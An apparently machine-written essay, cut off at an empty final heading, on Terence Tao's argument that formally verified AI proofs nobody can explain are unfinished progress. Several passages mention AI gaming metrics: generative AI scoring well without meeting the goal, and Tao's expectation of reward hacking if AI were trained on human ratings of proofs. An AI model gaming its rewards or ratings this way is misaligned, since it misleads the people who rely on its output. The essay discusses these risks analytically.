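# Terence Tao on whether AI-generated proofs without human insight advance mathematics

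## What does a proof give besides certainty?

A mathematical proof derives a new statement by logical steps from statements mathematicians already accept, so anyone who accepts those statements must also accept the new one. Until recently, a person had to find the proof and usually learned why the statement was true while searching for it. AI systems now find proofs too, including proofs of famous open problems, and computer programs can check every step without anyone following the reasoning.

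In 2006, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. He is open to using machines in mathematics. In 2014, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), he predicted that mathematicians might one day work in groups of hundreds, with computers instead of human referees checking the results.

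At the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026, Tao asked the audience to assume that AI will soon manage a reasonable fraction of mathematical tasks, and then to think about the goals of mathematics (Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). In the essay that grew out of the lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), he describes an awkward case in which an AI produces a long proof, a computer confirms it, and nobody understands it, including the people who wrote the prompt. Nobody doubts the theorem, so what, if anything, is missing?

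### What a proof assistant checks

In principle, a mathematician who doubts a proof can ask for more detail until every step just applies an axiom or a rule of inference. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao and Tanya Klowden, who comes from the study of art, say this standard gives mathematicians their rare ability to agree. Their example is Edward Nelson, who announced in 2011 that the usual axioms of arithmetic contradict one another. His claim was very far from the mainstream, but when other mathematicians pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument, he accepted the correction and withdrew the claim.

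Hardly anyone writes proofs out that far, though. Authors skip steps that experts can fill in, and mistakes in the literature are common. Papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and Klowden and Tao concede that referees check every line only in the most important cases.

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every line of a proof. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in a precise computer language, and the assistant's core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems that the file declares or imports. Mathematicians call this formal verification, and it means that readers no longer have to trust the author that the proof is correct. Tao thinks a solved problem should pass through five stages, of which formal verification is the second.

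The Lean manual explains what a user still takes on trust. An author can leave a gap in a proof with the keyword "sorry", and the editor will still mark a later theorem that relies on it as successful, so a careful user also has Lean list every axiom the proof depends on. Lean's developers put AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. For high-risk cases of this kind, they recommend that someone write the theorem statement separately, in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and confirms that it proves the statement in the file. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the code of the kernel and of comparator, the isolation, and the person who wrote the statement.

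### The formal statement and the intended one

That last item is the first limit of formal verification that Klowden and Tao discuss. A proof assistant certifies that an argument establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is the intended one. Their example is Fermat's Last Theorem, that the equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers for whole-number exponents n above 2. The usual wording leaves unstated that natural numbers start at 1. An AI that lets them start at 0 can "disprove" the theorem at once, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ, and a proof assistant will certify the disproof.

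Such mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of a standard calculus theorem, which states that a continuous function on a compact set (on the number line, one that is closed and bounded) reaches a highest value. One version is correct. Another is false because it omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. The third swaps the order of "there is" and "for every", so it states only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, because both points can be the same. Lean would verify it, and a later author could cite it as if it were the real theorem.

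Even published reference translations can be wrong. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) describes a formal statement about vector spaces that a well-known benchmark released as correct, but that expert annotators later judged unfaithful and rewrote. In tests of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that turns students' written proofs into Lean, experts found that 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones were translated unfaithfully. In 12 of those 22, the student had made a small error that Lean would not compile, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the software fixed it, so Lean checked something the student had not written. These rates come from coursework and may not carry over to research, where experts often write the key statement by hand.

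Klowden and Tao add in a footnote that someone could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly altering a key definition in Mathlib, the large shared library that Lean proofs build on. They note that the growth of large collaborations, which they otherwise welcome, may make such an attack easier.

They conclude that formal verification can greatly reduce the need for human review without removing it. That seems right, and the remaining work looks manageable in most cases, because a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, and an expert can read them even when nobody can read the rest. The effort of formalizing is also becoming less of an objection. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao wrote that formalizing a proof takes five to ten times as much effort as writing it, and called formalization too tedious for systematic use. By early September there was a Lean formalization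 of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to the blog post *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026). If mistranslation and tedium were the only problems, better tools and careful readers would probably solve them.

### Two proofs of one small fact

A small example, which is not Tao's, shows what else a reader might want from a proof. One proof that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n works by cases. The remainder of n³ − n on division by 6 depends only on the remainder of n, which must be 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, so it is enough to check those six values. For them, n³ − n equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, which are all multiples of 6.

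The other proof rewrites the expression as (n − 1)n(n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. At least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6.

Both proofs are valid, and a proof assistant would accept either. But the factorization can lead a reader to see 6 as 1 × 2 × 3, and then to guess that a product of k consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by k!, the product of the numbers from 1 to k. With four numbers, 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 is 1,680, or 70 times 24. The guess is correct, though the factorization doesn't quite prove it. For larger k, the same number may supply several of the factors, so one has to keep track of them or find another idea. One idea that works for positive numbers is that the product divided by k! counts the ways of choosing k things from a collection, so it must be a whole number. Checking the six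 remainders doesn't suggest this generalization. Extending the check to ten consecutive numbers takes 3,628,800 cases and shows nothing about eleven. However, the same method can test any polynomial with whole-number coefficients against any divisor, with no cleverness required.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives a more consequential example, two proofs that the product of two sums of two squares is again a sum of two squares. The ancient mathematician Diophantus noticed, for instance, that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2² multiply to 65, which is 8² + 1². A few lines of school algebra prove the theorem but, in Avigad's view, leave it mysterious. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Each has a "norm", a² + b², and the norm of a product equals the product of the norms, which is the theorem. Extending the integers in this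 way, and studying the symmetries of the larger system, is now fundamental to number theory. Avigad points out that if proofs served only to establish truth, it would be hard to explain why mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of theorems they already have.

Avigad proposes treating understanding as a set of abilities to reason, which one can study in a student, an expert or a program. On that account, the difference between the two proofs about n³ − n is fairly concrete, since a reader of the second can do something that a reader of the first can't. The account also leaves open that a machine might have these abilities and people might not, so we need a further argument to show that human understanding is what counts.

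### Thurston, and mathematics as a longer story

The geometer William Thurston gave the classic statement of that further view in 1994, in *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He held that mathematicians succeed when their work "enables *people* to understand and think more clearly and effectively" about mathematics (his italics). He compared getting results without that understanding to a computer beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that the printout wasn't what he wanted.

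Thurston's larger example was the four-colour theorem, which says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computation, and many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thought this was mainly because they wanted a proof that people could understand, not because they doubted the result. Klowden and Tao instead stress that nobody could practically check the computation by hand, and that mathematicians came to accept the proof as they worked out new standards, such as sharing code that others can run.

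Thurston's own career gives better evidence. As a young man, he proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in what he calls a conventional, formidable style. Within a couple of years, people were advising one another to stay out of the field, and graduate students stopped studying it, though many approachable questions remained. He blames how hard his papers were for newcomers to get into, and a reward system that left little credit for anyone else. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and seminars formed around them. This is one man's recollection, and it doesn't separate the two causes, but it shows that even before AI, correct theorems could drive people out of a field even when their author understood them perfectly.

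Thurston's essay was a reply to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had the opposite worry. They cited his work on three-dimensional spaces as a case where a major insight with incomplete proofs could block a field. Thurston also asked for more care with proofs, and he thought formalizing mathematics on computers was very worthwhile, although in 1994 it was out of reach for most purposes. He objected to mistaking the written record for the knowledge itself, which he thought was mainly in the minds of a community of mathematicians.

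In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) gives a more practical reason to care about explanations. People who don't understand a subject can't work out which question they need answered, so they can't simply ask mathematicians or machines for answers and do without the explanation.

Tao wrote about what makes mathematics good long before AI could prove anything of note. His 2007 essay *What is good mathematics?* lists 21 qualities that work may have, including rigour, insight, usefulness, beauty and good exposition. He observes that work that is good in one of these ways tends to lead to work that is good in others, and suggests that the best mathematics belongs to a larger story that continues to produce new results.

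His case study is Szemerédi's theorem. Endre Szemerédi proved that any set containing a positive proportion of the integers contains evenly spaced sequences, like 5, 11, 17, 23, of every finite length. Mathematicians later found three more proofs, using ergodic theory (the long-run behaviour of dynamical systems), Fourier analysis, and hypergraphs (a generalization of networks). These weren't needed to establish the theorem, but each opened areas of research that the other proofs had not. Ben Green and Tao combined ideas from several of the proofs to show that the prime numbers contain evenly spaced sequences of every length, which none of the four could show as it stood.

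A proof can supply useful ideas even when it is hard to follow or partly wrong. Szemerédi's original argument was, in Tao's words, "not easily comprehended", but it contained a tool for analysing large networks that has since found many uses. Green and Tao took one ingredient from a paper that its authors had retracted over an unrelated error. Tao did pick a success story, though, and he admits that without hindsight it is difficult to say which results will turn out this way.

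### The "smell" of a proof

Klowden and Tao say that experts judge a proof partly by its "smell", an impression of whether the argument is convincing that they form well before checking the steps. A good smell comes in part from what Klowden and Tao call a causal narrative, which shows how the assumptions lead to the conclusion and which steps matter most, which are new, and which are routine. In the example above, the factorization is the key step and the rest is routine.

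A proof's narrative gives readers confidence in the result, because one wrong sign can invalidate a long calculation, whereas a local error in an argument with a clear strategy can usually be fixed. The narrative also lets readers learn where else the method might apply. Formal verification makes the first benefit much less important but does not provide the second.

According to Klowden and Tao, writing something that looked like a good proof used to require most of the thinking that goes into one, so the look was decent evidence of the thinking. AI can now produce something that looks like a proof, and increasingly a correct proof, without going through the steps by which a person would have found it. When they wrote, Klowden and Tao still considered deep conjectures beyond the reach of AI working alone. The results of 2026 have made that remark out of date, and have made it harder to ignore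 that a proof can be produced without the thinking it used to require.

De Toffoli and Duede (2026) make the same point in *After Math*, another guest post on Tao's blog, by distinguishing two notions of proof. A logical proof is one that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. A proof can now be logical without being intelligible. The two used to go together, because nobody could construct an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true.

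The second limit Klowden and Tao see in formal verification is that a computer can check only the deductions in a mathematical argument. An argument also includes what they call a penumbra of rules of thumb, experiments and reflection on the method, which helps readers understand why the argument works, whether it extends to other settings, why anyone would pursue the question, and how to rebuild the proof from basic principles. Human authors tend to supply some of this as they write. An AI trained only for formal correctness might instead produce "odorless" proofs, which resemble good human writing and pass verification but yield far less insight than one would expect. The solutions by AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, to problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad may be an early example. They were formally correct but had many redundant or inexplicable steps.

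Formalizing a human proof doesn't necessarily preserve its penumbra either. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that software often takes a theorem's statement from a text and then searches for any sequence of steps that proves it. The resulting proof can certify the theorem but have little to do with the author's reasoning, so it may leave the author's argument unchecked.

The prediction about odorless proofs applies only to systems trained for correctness at the expense of everything else. It does not rule out an AI that explains its proofs well, and Klowden and Tao accept this. They treat the ability to explain and defend a piece of work as a sign of understanding that separates people from machines "for now", and they ask whether mathematicians would have to change their criteria for understanding if AI acquired it too.

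Tao has welcomed a similar separation. The blog post *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, which is critical of him, quotes a July 2024 lecture in London in which he said that the "great promise" of formalization projects was to decouple high-level conceptual skill from low-level technical skill. Members of a large team would no longer need to trust one another's mathematics, because the software would check it. That hope is broadly consistent with his later worry as long as somebody on the team understands the concepts, but when an AI finds a proof and Lean checks it, there may be nobody who does.

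## Does a verified proof that nobody can explain count as progress?

Tao considers a verified proof unfinished if nobody can explain it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, dated August 18, 2026, he keeps the working hypothesis of his Congress lecture, that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. He asks readers to assume this for the sake of argument, whether or not they believe it or want it, so that he can set aside the public debate about what the tools can do.

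### Solved problems as a proxy

Tao's partial list of goals includes solving problems, developing theories, training students, sustaining a community and making works of lasting beauty. In the past, progress on one of these usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique to do it. Other researchers took up the technique, students learned it, textbooks followed, and sometimes the theory turned out to be useful elsewhere. So mathematicians could reward solved problems, which are easy to count, as a proxy for goals that are hard to measure. According to Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026), solving an open problem is also the easiest way to verify that someone has done something both new and interesting.

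The link between solving problems and advancing a field was never perfect. Thurston's theorems about foliations solved major problems, but they also contributed to mathematicians leaving the field. Tao expects AI to make such failures much more common because of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For instance, a department that hires by number of papers gives applicants a reason to split one good paper into three.

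He gives two reasons why AI is particularly likely to have this effect. First, generative AI optimizes for output that looks satisfactory, so it tends to find ways to score well without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Second, AI companies benefit from achievements they can demonstrate and quote, and these tend to be the same things mathematicians have used as proxies.

The technical reason needs adjusting for formally verified proofs, which have to be correct and not just look right. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) describes a mechanism that fits them better. In mathematics, Gamburd writes, the reward that matters most in training is the proof assistant's result, which is the same for readable and unreadable proofs. On that account, training pushes AI towards correct proofs but does nothing to promote understanding.

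Tao's position has hardened since August. In September, he and 24 other Fields Medallists signed the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), which describes problem solving as a tool and proxy for conceptual understanding. In the slides for an October lecture, *Math 2.0* (2026), he wrote that problem solving used to be a largely accurate proxy and that blindly optimizing it any further is "actively harmful".

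### From one goal to five stages

To show what the proxy leaves out, Tao states the obvious goal of problem solving, looks for a way to meet it and still fail, and then revises the goal. He analyzes only problem solving, and says theory building matters at least as much and needs its own analysis.

Tao starts from the obvious goal of solving as many open problems as possible and adds that someone must verify the solutions. Without that requirement, the goal encourages wrong solutions, as mathematicians knew before AI. Anyone in the field with a public email address receives supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

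AI and formal verification can meet this second goal with a proof that nobody understands. In August, Tao thought mathematicians might soon face such a proof of a major result. Three weeks later, OpenAI announced a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and 616,000 lines of Lean. When Gamburd wrote about the proof shortly afterwards, nobody had publicly reported reading it in full. Tao's third goal also requires that mathematicians be able to understand the result from a clear account of it.

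AI writes with nearly flawless spelling and grammar, but Tao finds that it often dwells on trivial steps and hurries past the new ones, or even obscures them. He gave an example in his May 2 keynote at Stanford's *Future of Mathematics Symposium*, recorded in an anonymous transcript, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*. A ten-page AI solution to an open problem was correct, but one of its key lemmas was just Mertens's theorem, a standard result about prime numbers. A human author would have cited the theorem by name, but the AI proved it without naming it, which made a routine step look like the core of the argument.

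Tao also thinks that writing can be too polished. Where a human author struggled, the text usually keeps some "natural friction", such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph that the author clearly rewrote several times. These signs show readers where to slow down. AI polishing may remove them along with the typos and leave a text that is "easy to read and hard to learn from". His evidence is a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in notes by a younger and very frustrated Tao. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually sought them out.

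This is only Tao's experience, and he is an unusually able reader. Other people found Thurston's papers difficult and left the subject. Friction probably helps when it shows readers which steps are hard, and does harm when every step is equally hard to read. A careful writer or a well-designed AI could also mark the hard steps on purpose, so this looks like an argument only against polish that hides them.

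Even a clear proof may go unused, so the fourth goal is for other mathematicians to digest the result and accept it, which means valuing it and building it into their own work. Authors can help by describing their false starts and how they found the idea, whereas current AI tools reveal little about how they reached a result. But Tao holds that acceptance is a slow, human process that authors and their tools can't complete alone. Volunteer editors and referees do most of this work and get little credit for it.

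The last revision adds canonicalization, in which mathematicians replace a result's first proof with its best one, state the result at its natural level of generality and add it to textbooks. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. The Simons Foundation reported that he told the Congress that engineers and physicists aren't going to dig through the latest research journal papers. AI also depends on this stage, because it learned its mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries organizing.

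The single goal has become the five-stage pipeline: proof generation, verification, clear exposition, acceptance by the community, and canonicalization. Tao thinks only the first was ever an explicit goal. On a panel at the same Congress, which appears in Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?*, the Fields Medallist Akshay Venkatesh doubted that proof is the central activity of mathematics. He sees his own work as closer to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar.

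### Proof indigestion

Journals, prizes, hiring rules and the habit of crediting whoever proves a result first all developed when proofs were rare and hard to obtain, whereas AI makes them plentiful. If proofs are generated faster but the later stages don't speed up, unfinished work piles up between the stages, which Tao calls "proof indigestion".

Suppose, for illustration, that people and AI generate 100 proofs a month, referees check 20, and mathematicians absorb 5 into their own work. The backlog of unrefereed proofs would grow by 80 a month and reach 960 after a year. The backlog of refereed but unabsorbed proofs would grow by 15 a month and reach 180.

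| Invented case, per month | Generated | Refereed | Absorbed | Growth of unrefereed pile | Growth of unabsorbed pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 20 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| Generation doubles | 200 | 20 | 5 | 180 | 15 |
| Generation and refereeing double | 200 | 40 | 5 | 160 | 35 |

Generating twice as many proofs does not help mathematicians absorb any more of them. Formal verification might make it possible to referee twice as many as well, but the additional refereed proofs would still be waiting for mathematicians to absorb them.

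The example leaves out the choice of what to read. If referees can pick the best 20 of 200 proofs, the five that mathematicians absorb may be better, in which case generating more proofs does some good. But somebody has to recognize the best proofs before reading them. Tao accepts that AI could help by flagging submissions with missing verification, poor attribution or incoherent writing, but he doesn't think it can replace human referees.

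The example also treats the capacity to absorb proofs as fixed, but at Stanford Tao suggested it might shrink. He compared AI to fast cars on streets built before the automobile, where better cars can make traffic worse. He imagined a million lines of tangled Lean code proving the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. People would learn only that the classification is true, and fewer would volunteer to write a well-organized version, because they would get less credit for a proof that was no longer the first.

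A questioner at Stanford pointed out that mathematicians have digested opaque proofs before, as they did with Szemerédi's theorem. Tao agreed, and added that even an incomprehensible AI proof might inspire better ones. But he worries that, while there used to be roughly enough people to digest what others proved, there won't be if a hundred such results arrive and only one person can digest them. He also concedes that papers were getting longer and referees more overworked before modern AI. His argument therefore depends more on the number of AI proofs than on anything peculiar to them.

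### The expert-talk rule

Tao proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. If no person can do this, he writes, the proof "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified".

He had proposed a similar test in May. According to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026), he told the symposium that the correct metric is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions". At the time he divided the work into generation, verification and digestion, and described verified but undigested AI solutions as only two-thirds of a proof. The August wording unfortunately leaves out the questions. An author could memorize an AI-written talk but would have trouble answering an expert who asked why a step works.

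It is easy to confuse whether a theorem is true, whether the paper is fit to publish, and whether the field has advanced. Tao doesn't deny that a formally verified theorem is true, and the expert-talk rule applies only to publication. Whether the field has advanced depends mostly on acceptance and canonicalization, which may take years. The web essay *Mathematics and AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes truth from progress, arguing that AI threatens the human infrastructure for understanding mathematical truth but not the truth itself, which "simply exists".

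Passing the expert-talk rule doesn't guarantee that a paper will have any influence, and a proof that fails it can still help the field if knowing that the theorem is true leads someone to a better proof, as Tao allows. So "incomplete" is a reasonable word as long as it doesn't mean "worthless", though it is slightly odd to call a formally verified proof incomplete when it has no missing steps. The work on the problem is incomplete, and Tao did say at Stanford that mathematicians should redefine what a solution is.

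The drawback of the rule is that nobody can digest a result they can't see. Tao presumably means journal publication, since he also lists a public registry of formalized proofs among the useful new infrastructure. The registry could hold a verified but unexplained proof until someone works it out.

### Could AI explain its own proofs?

The problem may be temporary, since AI may soon write excellent explanations. Tao expects considerable improvement, as his working hypothesis predicts. In autumn 2026, AI's explanations still needed improvement. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, a guest post on Tao's blog, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) found "tremendous ideas" in the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, but called the papers "atrociously written".

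Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*. They had three AI models prove all 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*, citing only definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in a standard English translation of Euclid. The AI proofs were also longer, averaging between 375 and 702 words depending on the model, compared with 314 in the translation. The models tended to argue from definitions and axioms where Euclid would use a later, more established result, and changing the prompt didn't remove this tendency.

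Some of this is because the models often followed Euclid's route but cited axioms that he left unstated. The study measured citations, not whether anyone understood the proofs, and a beginner might even prefer the longer version. Newer models showed no steady trend. Claude Fable 5.1 took a different route from Euclid in 34 of the 465 proofs, compared with 119 to 138 for the older Claude Opus 4.6, but GPT-6 Astra did so in 161.

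Similar evidence comes from *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026), which measured "logical compression" in formal proofs, roughly how much a proof saves by establishing an intermediate result once and reusing it. AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the compression available to them, compared with 73% for proofs in Mathlib, the shared Lean library. Among proofs that use no automation, the gap was smaller, with 55% for AI-written proofs and 86% for Mathlib. Well-chosen intermediate results do much to make an argument reusable, so this is at least indirect evidence about digestion.

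None of this rules out AI learning to explain proofs. Tao mainly replies that explanation is only the third stage, and that acceptance still depends on other people. When someone at Stanford asked whether developers could train AI on human feedback about digestion, he answered "no". He expected reward hacking, in which a system learns to earn good ratings without doing the job, and papers that seem to explain but stress the wrong things. Some papers also turn out to be important only years later, so ratings given when they appear can't reflect that importance.

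This reply seems right about acceptance, but it leaves AI a large role in everything that leads up to it. An AI that patiently answered an expert's questions would help people meet the expert-talk rule sooner and absorb more proofs, though they would still have to work through each one themselves. As Cohn points out, no teacher, book or video can give people a deep understanding while they sit passively. They have to question the ideas and rebuild them for themselves, which takes time however good the explanation is.

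### Is a true answer enough?

Another objection is that a true answer can be useful even if nobody understands why it is true. Many papers prove theorems by assuming a famous conjecture, and any correct proof of the conjecture, however unreadable, would remove that assumption from all of them. Tao's own example is explicit number theory, where researchers work out the exact constants in known bounds. Improving one constant should improve others, much as changing one cell of a spreadsheet updates the rest. The work is tedious and teaches little, and he would happily leave it to AI.

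Cohn takes a harder line, regarding an impenetrable solution as barely progress at all. He holds that understanding and utility are "inseparable" because people who lack understanding can't tell which answer they need. He cites Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a statement about how addition and multiplication interact. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid, but says other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully and it hasn't had the influence one would hope for. By contrast, Maryna Viazovska solved a sphere-packing problem that Cohn had worked on for years, and he considers this a gain for himself too because her solution opened up lines of work he could join.

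The Mochizuki case is a weaker guide to AI proofs than it looks, because other mathematicians dispute whether his proof is correct. That gives them a reason to avoid building on it that wouldn't apply to a formally verified theorem. The conditional theorems and Tao's constants also show that "inseparable" is too strong for individual results. Cohn's claim is more convincing about mathematics as a whole. The conditional theorems exist only because people understood the subject well enough to know what would follow from an answer. If nobody understood the new results, good questions might eventually become scarce, though that would take time and AI might pose some of its own.

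### Proofs too large for one person

Mathematicians already accept proofs that no one person can check. Appel and Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check nearly two thousand configurations. Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, also relied on a great deal of software. According to *Should human beings be permitted to practice mathematics unaccompanied*, there was too much for people to verify by hand, so Hales started a project to verify the proof formally, which finished in 2014. If these proofs count as progress, it may seem unfair to hold AI-generated proofs to a higher standard.

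Gamburd replies that in both cases people devised the strategy and could explain it to one another. The computer's share was tedious but not mysterious. Haken told a congress in 1978 that the machine could print the full proof, "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?" He and Hales could surely have passed the expert-talk rule, which requires a clear account of the argument but doesn't require the speaker to have checked every case. AI-assisted work can pass it too. Before OpenAI's announcement, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with machine assistance, and Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

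The difficult case is a proof with no strategy that a person could follow. Gamburd distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, and he expects AI to produce the second kind soon. The expert-talk rule requires someone to read an unread proof before publication, but it would keep an unreadable one out of journals indefinitely, even if other mathematicians relied on the theorem every day. Tao doesn't say what should happen to unreadable proofs. Journals could publish the theorem as a verified fact and the problem could stay open, in the sense that matters to Tao, until someone finds a proof that people can explain.

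### Keeping up with good ideas

The computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) raises a difficulty other than illegible proofs in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, another guest post on Tao's blog. He reports that the AI systems he has worked with already produce "beautiful new ideas", not just impressive calculations, and he expects people to be unable to keep up. This reminds him of fellow students who could understand the mathematics but needed much longer than the quickest. Nearly all of those slower students gave up on research, and he fears that professional mathematicians may now decide to do the same.

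Sahai wants people to keep understanding because of the decisions they will face. He imagines an AI designing a huge fusion power plant on principles nobody had thought of. Before anyone builds it, he would want communities of people to understand why it works and why they should believe it is safe. A theorem about the plant holds only within a mathematical model, so somebody has to judge whether the model fits the real machine.

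This only partly supports Tao. Sahai sees no reason for people to repeat work that AI does more reliably, "even including proving mathematical guarantees". Someone deciding about the plant needs to understand the model and the evidence for it, and might do so without following the proof. Sahai's argument therefore supports the need to understand what a theorem means in practice more than it supports the expert-talk rule.

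Sahai considers the reply that AI will make each mathematician so much more effective that fewer could do the job. He answers that deep understanding takes time and people can work only at a human pace. He proposes that many research groups, with steady funding and help from AI, each spend a term or a year on one set of AI-produced ideas. In the invented example above, the groups would be trying to raise the five.

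## What have AI-found results given mathematicians so far?

The AI results of 2026 are a rough test of Tao's worry about proof indigestion. Mathematicians could explain one famous result within days but may need years to explain another. Much of the difference comes from how long the argument is and whether anyone has written it for people to read.

### The Erdős problems

Many of AI's first successes in research mathematics were answers to questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had left open. By February 2026, according to Scientific American, AI tools had helped get about 100 of his problems marked as solved in about four months. Most of this help was literature search. A mathematician would ask ChatGPT about a problem and learn that somebody had already published the answer. Finding these proofs is useful, but because people wrote them, they don't test whether mathematicians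 can learn from an AI's own work.

AI has also produced new proofs. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that Tao considered one by GPT-5.2 Pro "still somewhat clunky" but readable enough to convey the main ideas. He thought a few rounds of editing brought it near the standard of a research paper. He cautioned that Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and that many of the easier ones had never had serious attention. In February he described the early successes as easy wins.

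Some of the problems solved later were not easy. Problem 1196 concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. People who had tried it began by translating it into probability theory. GPT solved it without that translation, but Tao told Nature that the solution still implied a link between numbers and probability. The solution didn't state this link, so a person had to notice it.

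On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that the proof used ideas from a distant field and that people improved on the result within weeks. This is close to what Tao hopes for, since an AI supplied an idea and mathematicians developed it further. But it took a group of experts to vouch for this one proof, and by August no expert had vouched for some of the AI solutions people had submitted to other Erdős problems.

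### Ten problems with referees

These successes are hard to generalize from because companies choose which ones to announce. The First Proof project instead gives AI systems problems that its organizers have picked beforehand. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the project's second test, for which the organizers collected ten problems from research mathematicians who had proofs of at most eight pages and had kept them off the internet. The organizers ran four AI systems themselves, allowing one attempt, 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts then refereed the anonymized answers, with at least two experts assigned to each. Tao was a principal investigator of one of the four systems, which came from his university.

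For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that the editors rated essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. For two more, the best attempt needed major repairs. No system made substantial progress on the last problem, which was in metric geometry. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the total of seven combines the results of all four systems. The best single system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

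The pass mark was mainly a test of correctness, since the organizers told referees that a correct and comprehensible solution deserved at least "minor revisions", however bad its writing or citations. In their comments, the referees repeatedly found that the AI solutions treated routine steps in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Tao made much the same complaint that summer. Several solutions to a problem by the geometer Richard Schwartz followed an earlier paper of his down to the labels T, B, D and H, and two of them never cited it. But the referees thought that one solution in computability theory was perhaps slightly better written than a typical human one.

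A correct proof can miss a connection to other mathematics, as happened with a problem in probability. Several biased coins each land heads with probability p, and the coins have weights that add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which, whatever the weights, the heads weigh at least p in total with probability at least p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who set the problem, had noticed that it was connected to an almost 40-year-old conjecture about sums of real numbers. They used a known partial result on that conjecture to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they considered spotting the connection the main novelty of their work. An AI system called ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k and, when k is at least 6, for p = 2/k. The result for 2/k appears to be new, and the referees were impressed. However, the system did not find the connection to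 the conjecture, so it missed the general range of p, and readers of its proof would not learn that the two problems are related.

The second batch tested models that were public in late May 2026, and stronger ones have followed. In the third batch, whose results came out on October 14, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The problems and the scoring had changed, so comparing the two batches doesn't give a clean measure of improvement. In keeping with Tao's argument, a submission can now score below zero, which penalizes a system for the work of reading its wrong proofs.

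### A counterexample anyone can check

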